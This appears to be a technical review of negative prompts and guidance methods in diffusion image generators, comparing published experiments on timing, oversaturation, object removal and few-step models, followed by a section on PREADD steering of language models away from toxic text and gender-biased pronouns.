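Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by predicting the same object in the same place, so that the subtraction cancels it. This works only if the two predictions coincide while the object is still forming. In a run that removed a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed run, the attention did not reach the right corner of the picture until step 8. By then the object was nearly complete, so the subtraction changed only fine details.

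Guidance multiplies the positive prediction by 1 + w and subtracts w times the negative one, so if both contain the plant equally strongly, it remains at that strength. To remove it, the negative prediction must contain (1 + w) / w times as much of the plant as the positive prediction, or about 1.15 times as much at w = 6.5. This is easiest when the user never asked for a plant and the model added one by default.

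Attention maps alone cannot show that late attention causes a failed deletion. Ban and colleagues tested this more directly by switching on the negative prompt at different steps and counting how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. For one pair of prompts, it needed about ten steps when it started at the first step and about four when it started at the sixth. Both runs therefore removed the object by about step 9 or 10, so the first five steps contributed almost nothing. Negative prompts that started after step 11 did not remove the object, probably because its shape was already settled.

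This experiment varies the timing and examines the finished picture, so it is good evidence that timing matters, whatever the attention maps mean. It is weaker evidence for cancellation, because other mechanisms could also stop working once an object has formed. Guo and Du named a car in both the positive and negative prompts and got a half-abstract car, which looks like partial cancellation. But their method reverses the negative prompt's contribution inside the attention layers instead of subtracting finished predictions.

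### Reverse activation

A negative prompt applied only at the start can add the very thing it was meant to exclude. Ban and colleagues took a prompt that did not produce glasses and used "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps, and the finished picture contained glasses. They call this reverse activation and attribute it to two effects.

The first is the inducing effect. Suppose the emerging picture is plain sky and the negative prompt is "Eiffel Tower". The positive prediction contains no tower to cancel, so the subtraction leaves a tower-shaped mark on the sky. The network then moves this odd image toward a typical one, and its positive prediction begins to point toward a tower.

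To test this, Ban and colleagues generated each image twice, once with an empty negative prompt and once with the object named in it. At every step they calculated how far the positive noise prediction pointed in the direction of the negative one, which stands for the object. The positive prediction pointed further in that direction when the negative prompt named the object. They averaged the results over ten seeds for each of five objects: the Eiffel Tower, glasses, a ceiling fan, a potted plant and a backpack.

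The second is the momentum effect, the tendency of noise predictions to keep their direction from one step to the next. Over the first 25 steps, the cosine similarity between successive predictions reached 99.5%, where 100% means the same direction. If the negative prompt stops after three steps, the positive prediction keeps pointing toward the object and nothing opposes it.

Ban and colleagues also describe an energy landscape in which typical images lie in valleys. Plain backgrounds occupy one valley and clear objects another, with a ridge of blurred, half-formed objects between them. Without a prompt for glasses, the sample stays in the background valley. A negative prompt applied early pushes the sample away from the object, the network's correction pushes it back, and momentum carries it over the ridge into the valley of clear objects.

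The measurements support parts of this explanation. The inducing test shows the direction of the correction, but the correction could stop at a plain background without going on to produce glasses. The test used an empty prompt for comparison, so an unrelated negative prompt might have the same effect. The momentum figure is weak evidence because successive noisy images are almost identical and most of the predicted noise is the same random static, so similarity would be high in any run. The energy landscape is only a drawing. Reverse activation appears in two illustrated examples, which show that it can happen but not how often.

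### What a later start repairs

Applying a negative prompt in the first steps can also change parts of the picture unrelated to the unwanted object. Those steps set the coarse layout, and at that stage the negative prediction may place its object anywhere, often in the middle. Subtracting that prediction shifts the layout without removing anything. Ban and colleagues therefore recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15.

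They compared this schedule with applying a negative prompt at every step, using 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and five seeds per caption. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, list the objects in each picture, then generated the picture again with one of those objects in the negative prompt.

| | Negative prompt at every step | Steps 5 to 15 only |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed, according to GPT-4V | 63% | 54% |
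| Object removed, according to human raters | 80% | 65% |

The published table's caption labels these columns in the reverse order, but the ratio printed beside them fits only the order used here. GPT-4V judged the image from the later start closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, and human raters did in 88%.

Delaying the negative prompt preserves more of the picture but removes the object less often. That trade-off may suit someone retouching an image, but not someone trying to keep nudity out of one, for whom failed removals matter more than preserving the picture. Other fixes vary the negative prompt's strength instead of its timing. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ties the strength to signs that the unwanted concept is present.

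### Timing in newer generators

Stable Diffusion 2 uses a U-Net, an older network design, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers that process text and image tokens together and are trained with flow matching. The evidence on when negative prompts take effect in the two newer models is mostly indirect.

Guo and Du mapped the attention to the negative prompt "umbrella" in a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. At steps 4 and 5, attention was strongest above people's heads, where umbrellas appeared if the researchers turned the suppression off. Here too, attention to the negative prompt settled on the relevant area only after the scene had begun to form. This is a single example, however, and because the model finishes in at most eight steps, its fifth step comes much later in the process than the fifth step of a 30-step run.

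If a negative prompt has to locate its object before removing it, it should have little opportunity to work in models with very few steps. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this prediction. They assembled 200 prompts for which FLUX-dev often adds an unrequested object, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom", and named that object in the negative prompt. An automated judge, which agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample, recorded whether the object was gone.

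| | Object absent without a negative prompt | Object absent with one, w = 2.5 | Image quality out of 5, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev, 28 steps | 14% | 71% | 4.7 and 3.9 |
| FLUX-schnell, 4 steps | 25% | 31% | 4.5 and 2.5 |

FLUX-schnell differs in its training as well as its number of steps, because its developers trained it specifically for fast generation. Guo and Du describe a more extreme case from earlier work on one-step generators, where the negative prediction comes from pure static and the result looks like a blend of the two prompts.

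Ko and colleagues also found object-shaped damage, similar to the mark that the inducing effect is thought to involve. Their method subtracts the negative prompt's contribution inside the attention layers and uses the same image features for both branches of the calculation. When they let the negative branch use its own features, the subtraction no longer lined up with the picture and left distortions shaped like a handbag and a lamppost.

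*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports another experiment on FLUX, in which a separate model learned to write a negative prompt for each denoising step. This model used nearly fixed wording at the first and last steps but adapted the wording at the middle steps to the subject, for instance by adding "blurry faces" for portraits. It did not develop this pattern for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the best schedule may depend on the generator.

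Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, argue that video transformers have the same delay but recommend the opposite remedy. Their negative prompts describe physically impossible events, such as droplets covering a cold glass from the first moment in a video of vapour condensing on it. They reason that the two predictions differ very little while the video is mostly noise, so the subtraction is too weak to prevent a bad layout. They derive this from the formula and do not measure it.

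Their remedy is to rescale the difference between the predictions to a constant size from the first step and compute the negative prediction along its own denoising path. Together with their specially written negative prompts, these changes raised the video model Wan2.1-14B's score on a physics benchmark from 0.40 to 0.50. The score was 0.47 without the rescaling, 0.48 without the separate path and 0.43 without either. These differences are small, but they suggest that strong early guidance need not be harmful. The two groups also had different aims. Ban and colleagues wanted to keep an existing picture and delete one object, while Hao and colleagues wanted the whole scene to unfold differently and had no earlier version to preserve.

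Results from speech generation also suggest that one schedule won't suit every case. In *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Zheng and Maleki (2025) switched from one negative condition to another partway through generation. With the same model, this made cloned voices more like the original speaker in English but not in Mandarin.

### Using the inducing effect on purpose

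*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* uses these effects to generate novel images. At each step, a vision-language model identifies what the partly formed image shows, and the software adds that term to the negative prompt. For "a new type of pet", the first term might be "cat". GPT-4o could not identify the kind of animal in about 87% of 100 pets made this way with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

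According to the paper, the inducing effect makes the images unfamiliar and the momentum effect keeps them that way, but the paper measures neither effect. Ordinary suppression would explain the result just as well, because removing cats, dogs and hamsters leaves mainly unfamiliar animals. If anything, the inducing effect as Ban and colleagues describe it should bring the named animals back.

In the experiment, the vision-language model's answers matched the finished image about 90% of the time within the first three to five steps, so the main subject emerges very early. In the published examples, applying the completed list from the first step gave more ordinary pictures than adding each name as its object appeared. Clearing the negative prompt after 10 to 15 of the 28 steps caused little loss of originality. Withdrawing a negative prompt therefore does not always restore what it suppressed,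 at least once the picture has taken shape, but Ban and colleagues withdrew theirs after only three steps.

### When the positive prompt names the object too

Negated instructions backfire on newer generators too. When Ko and colleagues added "without" and an object's name to their FLUX-dev prompts, the share of images that omitted the object fell from 14% to 4%.

A negative prompt may fail to remove an object that the positive prompt mentions, even if the positive prompt says to leave it out. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows examples from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 in which the positive prompt describes a plate of food or a cake and adds that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". The negative prompt is "A pink elephant", yet the elephant still appears, as do a gorilla and a white bear in the same test. These examples were selected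 to show failures, so they do not give a failure rate. A likely reason for the failures is that the positive prediction also contains a strong elephant, which is harder to cancel than an object the model added without being prompted, such as a plant. Operators who rely on negative prompts therefore also have to check the positive prompt for the unwanted object, including sentences that ask the model to leave it out.

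## Controlled tests on images: oversaturation, missed targets and repairs

Strong guidance causes oversaturation, a visible form of the overshoot that the proofs predict. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) measured the oversaturation in five image generators and traced much of it to one component of the guidance update.

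### Separating contrast from content

Their repair, adaptive projected guidance, works on the model's estimate of the finished picture, which the software can compute from the predicted noise at any step. This estimate is D_pos under the positive condition and D_neg under the negative one. Ordinary guidance adds w × (D_pos − D_neg) to D_pos. Each estimate is a long list of numbers, so one can treat it as a vector and split the difference into a part parallel to D_pos and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it.

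The parallel part is a multiple of D_pos, say k × D_pos. Adding w times that part gives

(1 + w × k) × D_pos

Adding the parallel part multiplies every value in the picture by the same factor. When k is positive, bright areas move toward white, dark areas move toward black and colours become more intense. With k = 0.02 and w = 14, the factor is 1.28 at a single step. In the example images, guidance with only the parallel part raised saturation and left detail as poor as without guidance. The orthogonal part alone improved detail without oversaturating the picture, so Sadat and colleagues remove the parallel part by default. The split has to use estimates of the finished picture, because splitting the noise predictions made almost no difference.

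Adaptive projected guidance also caps the length of the difference vector, and it subtracts a share of earlier steps' differences so that the same push doesn't build up.

Sadat and colleagues measured saturation as the average across all pixels, on a scale from 0 (grey) to 1 (pure colour). They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better, and both poor quality and lack of variety raise it. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated image, so it falls when a generator stops producing some kinds of image. Each cell in the table below gives the value for ordinary guidance, then for the repair.

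| Model | w | Saturation | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 3 | 0.46, 0.33 | 10.4, 6.5 | 0.48, 0.62 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1 | 0.37, 0.31 | 8.7, 4.9 | 0.57, 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3 | 0.37, 0.30 | 19.1, 9.3 | 0.35, 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 9 | 0.36, 0.27 | 27.5, 22.2 | 0.41, 0.49 |
| SDXL | 14 | 0.28, 0.18 | 26.3, 25.4 | 0.49, 0.50 |

The first three models generate images from category labels and the last two from text. The gains in FID and recall are large for the label-based models and very small for SDXL. The repair did not noticeably worsen how well the images matched their labels or prompts. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, can score the similarity between an image and its prompt. For Stable Diffusion, this score was 0.31 with and without the repair. For the label-based task, a classifier recognised the requested category in 96% of images with the repair,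 against 97% under ordinary guidance.

In a further test on EDM2-S with the projection switched off, the cap and the subtraction of earlier differences still lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37, about two-thirds of the full improvement. With the cap switched off instead, saturation was 0.34. The remedies overlap, so removing the parallel part is an effective way to reduce oversaturation but not the only one. Capping the difference also amounts to using a smaller w at the steps where the two predictions differ most.

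### A rival explanation and a re-test

Song and Lai (2025) attribute oversaturation to the low frequencies of an image, which are its broad shapes and smooth areas of colour (*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*). When they set the high frequencies, which are edges and fine textures, to zero in both predictions, the pictures lost detail but remained oversaturated.

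They then looked for patches whose low-frequency prediction changed unusually little from one step to the next. If guidance brightens the same patch slightly at every step, the changes add up until the patch is overexposed, whereas changes that alternate between brighter and darker cancel out. Setting the low-frequency signal to zero in these patches reduced the oversaturation in their example images. Doing the same in the fastest-changing patches did not, and sometimes ruined the picture.

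The repair Song and Lai built on this idea fits the explanation less well. It halves the low-frequency signal in the guidance term wherever the change since the last step is less than one standard deviation above average. They take this to cover two-thirds of the image, but with the normal distribution they assume, the figure would be about 84%. The method therefore weakens the push on colour and layout almost everywhere. When they restricted it to patches where the change was more than one standard deviation below average, saturation in Stable Diffusion 3 at w = 9 was 0.44, the same as under ordinary guidance. Their rule also ties the amount of weakening to the size of the affected area, so this test may have changed both.

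Song and Lai also re-tested adaptive projected guidance and found a smaller benefit than Sadat and colleagues, who invented it. On SDXL at w = 14, it lowered saturation from 0.39 to 0.36, compared with a drop from 0.28 to 0.18 in the original paper. Some of the gap may arise because Song and Lai used 20 denoising steps and default settings throughout, whereas Sadat and colleagues adjusted the cap and the subtraction for different models.

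The two teams' SDXL results can also be used to compare repairing strong guidance with simply using less of it, though neither team emphasises this comparison. The FID and CLIP values are comparable only within each study.

| SDXL | Saturation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance, w = 4 | 0.31 | 91.4 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary guidance, w = 14 | 0.39 | 112.7 | 17.4 |
| Adaptive projected guidance, w = 14 | 0.36 | 105.8 | 17.3 |
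| Low-frequency repair, w = 14 | 0.37 | 94.2 | 17.2 |

Ordinary guidance at w = 4 has lower saturation and a better FID than either repair at w = 14. The repairs reverse part of the quality loss from strong guidance but also lose part of its small gain in CLIP score, much as lowering w would. The evidence for the low-frequency repair is stronger on Stable Diffusion 3, where at w = 4 it improved saturation from 0.39 to 0.36, FID from 37.6 to 31.2 and the CLIP score from 16.5 to 16.8.

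Average saturation is a crude measure of damage because a colourful subject can raise it just as distortion can. Images that SDXL produced with no prompt had an average saturation of 0.37, higher than that of the guided images at w = 4, although their FID was far worse.

### Pushing away from something that isn't there

Both teams used an empty prompt as the negative condition. Koulischer and colleagues used the formula to show that a specific negative prompt raises a different problem. Let q be the probability that an image shows the unwanted concept. When the positive condition is an empty prompt, ordinary negative prompting targets the model's own distribution divided by q^w.

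An image with a q of one in a thousand and an image with a q of one in a million are both almost certainly acceptable. Yet at w = 1, the division raises the second image's weight relative to the first by a factor of 1,000. Guidance therefore keeps pushing an image away from the concept long after the concept is no longer a risk.

Koulischer and colleagues propose multiplying by 1 − q instead, the probability that the concept is absent. This favours the second picture by only 0.1%. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, as in the derivation of ordinary guidance, gives the same push away from the negative prediction but with a variable strength:

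λ × q / (1 − q)

The user sets the constant λ. The factor q / (1 − q) is 9 when the concept is 90% likely, 1 when it is 50% likely and about 0.01 when it is 1% likely, so the method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, has almost no effect until the concept begins to appear. In a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians where q has an exact formula, it sampled the intended distribution at λ = 1, while guidance of constant strength failed completely.

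For real images, the software has to estimate q during generation. Each of the two predictions implies a position for the next, slightly less noisy image. After each step, the software measures how far the actual image is from both positions. It raises its estimate of q if the image is closer to the position implied by the negative prediction, and lowers it otherwise. This needs no separate classifier. The starting estimate is low, often 1%, so the push is weak during the early steps, when a negative prompt can cause reverse activation. Because the estimate tends to fall by much more than it rises, Koulischer and colleagues scale down the changes and, in most experiments, add a slight upward bias.

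The first tests of Dynamic Negative Guidance used small images in ten classes, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). A general model was steered away from one class, using a second model trained only on that class for the negative prediction. A classifier counted the forbidden images that remained and checked whether the other nine classes still appeared equally often. When few forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance gave a better FID and class balance than constant strength for all four classes tested in each dataset. It also outperformed Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that varies the strength from pixel to pixel. Safe Latent Diffusion had the better FID at a more lenient setting, where aeroplanes were the forbidden class and still appeared in about 3% of images.

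Even the variable push changed how often the model produced the permitted classes. In one run that removed the digit 0, the model produced too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s.

### Related and unrelated negative prompts

The tests on Stable Diffusion 2 used five prompts that tend to produce certain objects without naming them. For a description of a British breakfast, the related negative prompt was "Egg, sausage" and the unrelated one was "The view of a skyline". Koulischer and colleagues generated 32 images per setting and used CLIP to measure each one's similarity to the image generated from the same starting noise without negative guidance. An ideal method would change the image when the negative prompt is related and leave it unchanged otherwise.

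They scored each method by its average similarity in the unrelated case minus its average similarity in the related case.

| Positive prompt | Constant strength | Dynamic Negative Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval feast | −0.015 | 0.053 |
| English breakfast | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| Dinner table | 0.017 | 0.080 |
| Art workshop | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Antique store | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| Mean of the five | 0.012 | 0.052 |

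The published average for constant strength is 0.007, but the five published values average 0.012. By either figure, an ordinary negative prompt changed the picture almost as much when it was unrelated to the scene as when it was related. For the medieval feast, the unrelated prompt "Kids playing football" changed the images more than the related one did. It removed the people from one image, probably because of the word "Kids".

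This is good evidence that a constant push has side effects, but the study did not check whether the eggs or candles were gone, so a method could score well by changing the related images in some irrelevant way. Koulischer and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each prompt, which an operator screening arbitrary requests could not do. The variable strength also reduces control. With an ordinary negative prompt, a higher setting always moved the image further from the original, but a higher λ sometimes did not, because q may fall before the concept appears.

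### Why few-step generators miss the target

Dynamic Negative Guidance still subtracts one prediction from another, which works only if the two have roughly the same layout. In a 30-step generator, each step changes the image slightly and both predictions start from the same partly formed picture. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain that subtraction fails in generators that finish in one to eight steps. After a single large step, the positive and negative predictions are already different pictures, so subtracting one from the other removes nothing cleanly and leaves severe artefacts. In an example from Guo and Du, a four-step model given the negative prompt "lake" for a Canadian winter landscape at w = 1.8 kept the lake and oversaturated the trees.

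Normalized Attention Guidance moves the subtraction into the attention layers. If Z_pos and Z_neg are what a patch of the image receives from the positive and negative prompts, the method computes

Z_pos + φ × (Z_pos − Z_neg)

This has the same form as ordinary guidance, but φ acts inside the network many times per step and cannot be converted to w. The software then limits the size of the result relative to Z_pos and blends it with Z_pos, so that later layers receive values similar to those they received in training. Without these two steps, quality fell rapidly once φ exceeded 5.

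Chen and colleagues tested seven generators, and FID and CLIP scores improved in all of them. On the four-step FLUX-schnell, FID fell from 25.5 to 24.5 and the CLIP score rose from 31.4 to 32.0. But the negative prompt in these tests was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores are evidence of better picture quality, not of object removal. They illustrate object removal with examples, including failures. As the setting φ increased, the CLIP score kept rising, but FID and a measure of human aesthetic preference were best at moderate values of about 4 to 8. Extreme values caused distortion and oversaturation.

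Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, varies the strength of suppression from patch to patch. Each prompt token has a value, a vector that carries its content to the patches that attend to it. Value Sign Flip puts the tokens of the positive and negative prompts in one list and reverses the sign of the negative tokens' values. A patch that is starting to look like an umbrella attends strongly to the negative token "umbrella" and is pushed strongly away from it, while a patch of pavement attends to it very little and hardly changes. In generators that process text and image tokens together, the software must also stop the reversed tokens from altering the positive prompt. Without this step, the images followed the prompt much less closely as suppression increased.

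To make the test hard, they used 200 negative prompts that typically named an essential part of the requested object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model judged whether the part was absent, whether the image otherwise matched the prompt and how good it looked.

| Method | Part absent | Prompt followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
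| Normalized Attention Guidance | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.97 |
| The same, adjusted for suppression | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.90 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.99 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28-step model | 30.0% | 100% | 0.96 |

Value Sign Flip removed the unwanted part most often, but its strong setting still failed in nearly half the images and lost the requested object more often. In a small human check, with ten prompts and two images for each, people also found that Value Sign Flip was better at removing the part, but not that its images looked better. They scored appearance at 0.82 for its quality setting and 0.90 for default Normalized Attention Guidance, while the automated scores had ranked the quality setting higher.

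Guo and Du also compared a negated instruction with a negative prompt on Qwen-Image, a slower open-weight model. The unwanted part was absent from 10% of images with the negated instruction and 19% with the negative prompt. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o omitted the unwanted part from 70.5% of images.

### Orthogonal guidance on FLUX-dev

Ko and colleagues tested these methods again in May 2026, along with their own, orthogonal negative guidance. It also works in the attention layers, but it subtracts only the part of Z_neg that is orthogonal to Z_pos. What the two prompts share, such as the general look of a bathroom, lies largely in the parallel part and stays in the picture. Z_pos has no component orthogonal to itself, so this is the same as keeping only the orthogonal part of Z_pos − Z_neg. Adaptive projected guidance uses the same projection, but applies it to the finished estimate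 instead of inside the network. When Ko and colleagues subtracted all of Z_neg, the images turned to noise before the unwanted object had reliably disappeared.

The vision-language model that checked for the unwanted object also rated prompt alignment and image quality from 1 to 5.

| FLUX-dev, 28 steps | Object absent | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 14.38% | 4.69 | 4.73 |
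| "Without" and the object added to the prompt | 3.88% | 4.68 | 4.77 |
| Value Sign Flip | 41.00% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 66.62% | 4.71 | 4.66 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, w = 2.5 | 71.12% | 4.30 | 3.91 |
| Image edited afterwards by Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.75% | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| Orthogonal negative guidance | 86.88% | 4.64 | 4.63 |

The new method lowers the alignment score by only 0.05 points and the quality score by only 0.10 points. The negated instruction backfired but barely changed either score, so checking image quality alone would not reveal the failure.

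The 14.38% baseline comes only from prompts for which FLUX-dev added the object in at least two of four trial images, so it does not describe ordinary prompts. Human judgements were less favourable than the automated score. In a survey covering 100 of the prompts, 111 participants selected every image that both lacked the object and matched the prompt. They accepted 71% of the images from orthogonal guidance, 52% from the editing model, 46% from Normalized Attention Guidance and 36% from the ordinary negative prompt.

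On the four-step FLUX-schnell, orthogonal guidance left out the object in 85% of images, Normalized Attention Guidance in 58% and Value Sign Flip in 27%, only slightly more than the 25% without any guidance. Guo and Du had ranked Value Sign Flip above Normalized Attention Guidance. They ran their main comparison on a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tried to remove essential parts, while Ko and colleagues used FLUX and mostly tried to remove optional objects. Each team also had more reason to find good settings for its own method, and each found its own method best. A ranking from one generator and one kind of target is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another.

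### Whether the repairs remove the trade-off

The studies do not all measure the same kind of success, and several do not test suppression at all.

| Study | Negative condition | Check that the target is gone | Measures of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat and colleagues; Song and Lai | Empty prompt | None | Saturation, FID |
| Koulischer and colleagues, small images | One class of image | Classifier | FID, class balance |
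| Koulischer and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Related or unrelated objects | None | Change from the unguided image |
| Chen and colleagues | "Low resolution, blurry" | Examples only | FID, human preference |
| Guo and Du | Often an essential part | Vision-language model | Ratings by the same model |
| Ko and colleagues | An object the model tends to add | Vision-language model, human survey | Ratings by the same model |

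Researchers who did vary the strength and measure suppression still found a trade-off between suppression and quality, but a milder one. Guo and Du tried 66 combinations of settings for Value Sign Flip and 287 for Normalized Attention Guidance. With Value Sign Flip, prompt-following and quality stayed above 90% until the unwanted part was absent from about 60% of images, and then quality declined. With Normalized Attention Guidance, quality had fallen to nearly 60% before suppression reached 50%.

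Orthogonal guidance comes closest to removing the trade-off, at least on FLUX-dev, where it suppressed more than an ordinary negative prompt and did less damage. But one image in eight still contained the object, and failures were more common when the object belonged to a place or an event, such as the lights in a photographer's studio. None of Ko and colleagues' prompts asked for the object the method was meant to remove. If one did, Z_pos and Z_neg would probably point in similar directions, and the projection would then keep much of the unwanted content, because it keeps whatever the two prompts share.

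## Controlled tests on text: strength, fluency and accuracy

Overshoot is often easy to see in an image but harder to detect in text, which can be grammatical and still be irrelevant, wrong or biased in a new direction. Researchers who steer language models therefore have to measure several things at once. Pei and colleagues ran the most detailed early experiment in 2023, for PREADD.

### PREADD on toxic prompts

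The main test used OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was not trained to follow instructions. It continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of more than 100,000 text openings with toxicity ratings. Pei and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random, separately took the 1,000 most toxic, and generated 32 tokens for each prompt. The prefix in the negative condition described the text as stereotyping, threatening, sexually explicit or profane, and the guidance strength was w = 1.

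Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is how poorly another model, here GPT-3, predicts the text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 63 means that GPT-3's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 63 equally likely tokens. Relevance was the similarity between numerical summaries of the texts' meaning.

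| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Relevance, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | .152 | .375 | 62.9 | .272 |
| Negated instruction | .200 | .441 | 66.3 | .282 |
| PREADD, fixed prefix | .134 | .299 | 69.1 | .253 |
| PREADD, matched prefix | .122 | .326 | 75.5 | .250 |

For the matched prefix, the software picked the one of 1,000 toxic sentences that most resembled the prompt. With the fixed prefix, toxicity on the toxic prompts fell by a fifth and perplexity rose by a tenth. FUDGE, an older method that needs a separately trained classifier, only lowered toxicity to .355 on the same prompts. The negated instruction, which raised toxicity, was the fixed prefix reworded to say that the text does not have the faults it described.

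The pattern was similar on GPT-J-6B, another model of about the same size. The fixed prefix lowered toxicity on the toxic prompts from .301 to .269 and left perplexity almost unchanged, while the negated instruction raised toxicity to .332.

Human raters confirmed the drop in toxicity. They labelled 400 continuations from each method and judged 56.0% of the unguided ones toxic, compared with 43.8% of the guided ones. The share they judged fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5% with guidance, and the share they judged relevant rose from 55.5% to 60.0%, but both differences could be due to chance. At this strength, the main failure was that much of the guided text was still toxic.

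An earlier, smaller study found less favourable results for quality. Raters chose the better of two continuations, one from each method.

| 100 pairs | Unguided better | Guided better | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 30% | 43% | 27% |
| Fluency | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Relevance | 42% | 31% | 27% |

Pei and colleagues set this study aside after inspecting the annotations. They found many pairs in which the guided text was much less toxic and only slightly less fluent or relevant, yet lost the comparison on fluency or relevance outright. Raters might have accepted the same text if they had seen it alone.

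That objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether guided text is good enough to use. But side-by-side comparison is better at detecting small losses, and the decision to change the method came after the results were known. With 100 pairs, none of the three margins is large enough to rule out chance. But the preferences on fluency and relevance agree with the automatic scores, which also worsened, so guidance at w = 1 probably made the text slightly worse.

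### What these scores leave out

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which depends on more than how well written it is. FUDGE had a perplexity of 26.6 on the toxic prompts, less than half that of the unguided model, because it sampled only from the 100 most likely tokens at each step. A polite continuation of an abusive opening is unusual, so it may have a high perplexity even if nothing is wrong with it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

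Automatic toxicity scores depend on the classifier, and Pei and colleagues warn that Perspective API misses some kinds of harm and may be biased against African-American English, a dialect problem that also appears in studies of side effects. An average score also can't show whether guidance removed the worst outputs or made many mild ones slightly milder. Readers see the prompt as well as the continuation, and when the researchers scored both together, toxicity on the toxic prompts fell only from .757 to .742.

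A 32-token continuation is only a sentence or two, which is too short to show whether a long answer would wander off topic, repeat itself or contradict what came before. It is also too short to show whether the steering lasts. As the model writes, the same new text follows both versions of the prompt, and the two predictions may start to depend more on that shared text than on the prefix. If the predictions become nearly equal, the steering signal disappears, which is known as guidance collapse.

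### Pronouns that move past the midpoint

The gender experiment in the same paper shows overshoot in text most clearly, because it has a natural target. Pei and colleagues gave OPT-6.7B sentences about 40 occupations that stopped just before a pronoun, then compared its probabilities for female and male pronouns. They defined bias as the distance of the female probability from 0.5, averaged over the occupations. Steering away from the prefix about gender stereotypes at w = 1 lowered bias from .201 to .157.

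The average conceals very different results for individual occupations.

| Occupation | Probability of a female pronoun, unguided | Guided | Negated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | .205 | .435 | .078 |
| Mechanic | .276 | .514 | .110 |
| Salesperson | .476 | .681 | .232 |
| Supervisor | .559 | .682 | .407 |
| Hairdresser | .699 | .750 | .639 |
| Nurse | .805 | .808 | .772 |

Guidance brought "mechanic" close to gender balance, but shifted "salesperson" from near balance to a strong female bias. In the full table, 25 occupations moved closer to 0.5, 14 moved further away and one stayed the same.

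The female probability rose for 33 of the 40 occupations, regardless of the stereotype. Of the ten occupations that already leaned female, only "cashier" moved toward balance, and eight leaned even further female, so the method did not reduce the model's stereotyping of nurses or hairdressers. The average improved because the other 30 occupations leaned male at the start, and a general push toward female pronouns moved most of them closer to balance.

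The guidance formula shows why. At w = 1, the guided odds of a female pronoun are the unguided odds squared, divided by the odds under the negative condition. Working backwards from the table gives only rough estimates, because it averages over many sentences. By these estimates, the sentence about gender stereotypes must have lowered the probability of a female pronoun to about .12 for "mechanic" and .28 for "salesperson". It evidently made male pronouns more likely for nearly every job, and guidance reversed that shift.

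These estimates are close to the probabilities under the negated instruction, which were .110 and .232. OPT-6.7B therefore seems to have responded to a sentence about stereotypes in much the same way whether the sentence affirmed or denied them. But on GPT-J-6B, the negated instruction did reduce bias, from .252 to .219, though PREADD reduced it further, to .146.

### Raising the strength

An appendix to the PREADD paper reports the same tests at several strengths. The toxicity, perplexity and relevance figures below are for the 1,000 most toxic prompts, and the last column comes from the pronoun test.

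| w | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .375 | 62.9 | .272 | .201 |
| 0.5 | .329 | 61.0 | .256 | .179 |
| 1 | .299 | 69.1 | .253 | .157 |
| 1.5 | .272 | 74.0 | .242 | .149 |
| 2 | .274 | 83.3 | .232 | .150 |
| 3 | .236 | 96.6 | .218 | .158 |
| 4 | .230 | 139.0 | .208 | .164 |
| 5 | .213 | 198.4 | .202 | .164 |

Toxicity keeps falling as the steering strength w increases, but perplexity rises faster. Raising w from 0 to 1 lowers toxicity by .076 and adds 6 points of perplexity, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers toxicity by .023 and adds 102 points. The toxicity score also becomes hard to interpret at high strength, since garbled text may contain fewer insults simply because it has fewer meaningful sentences.

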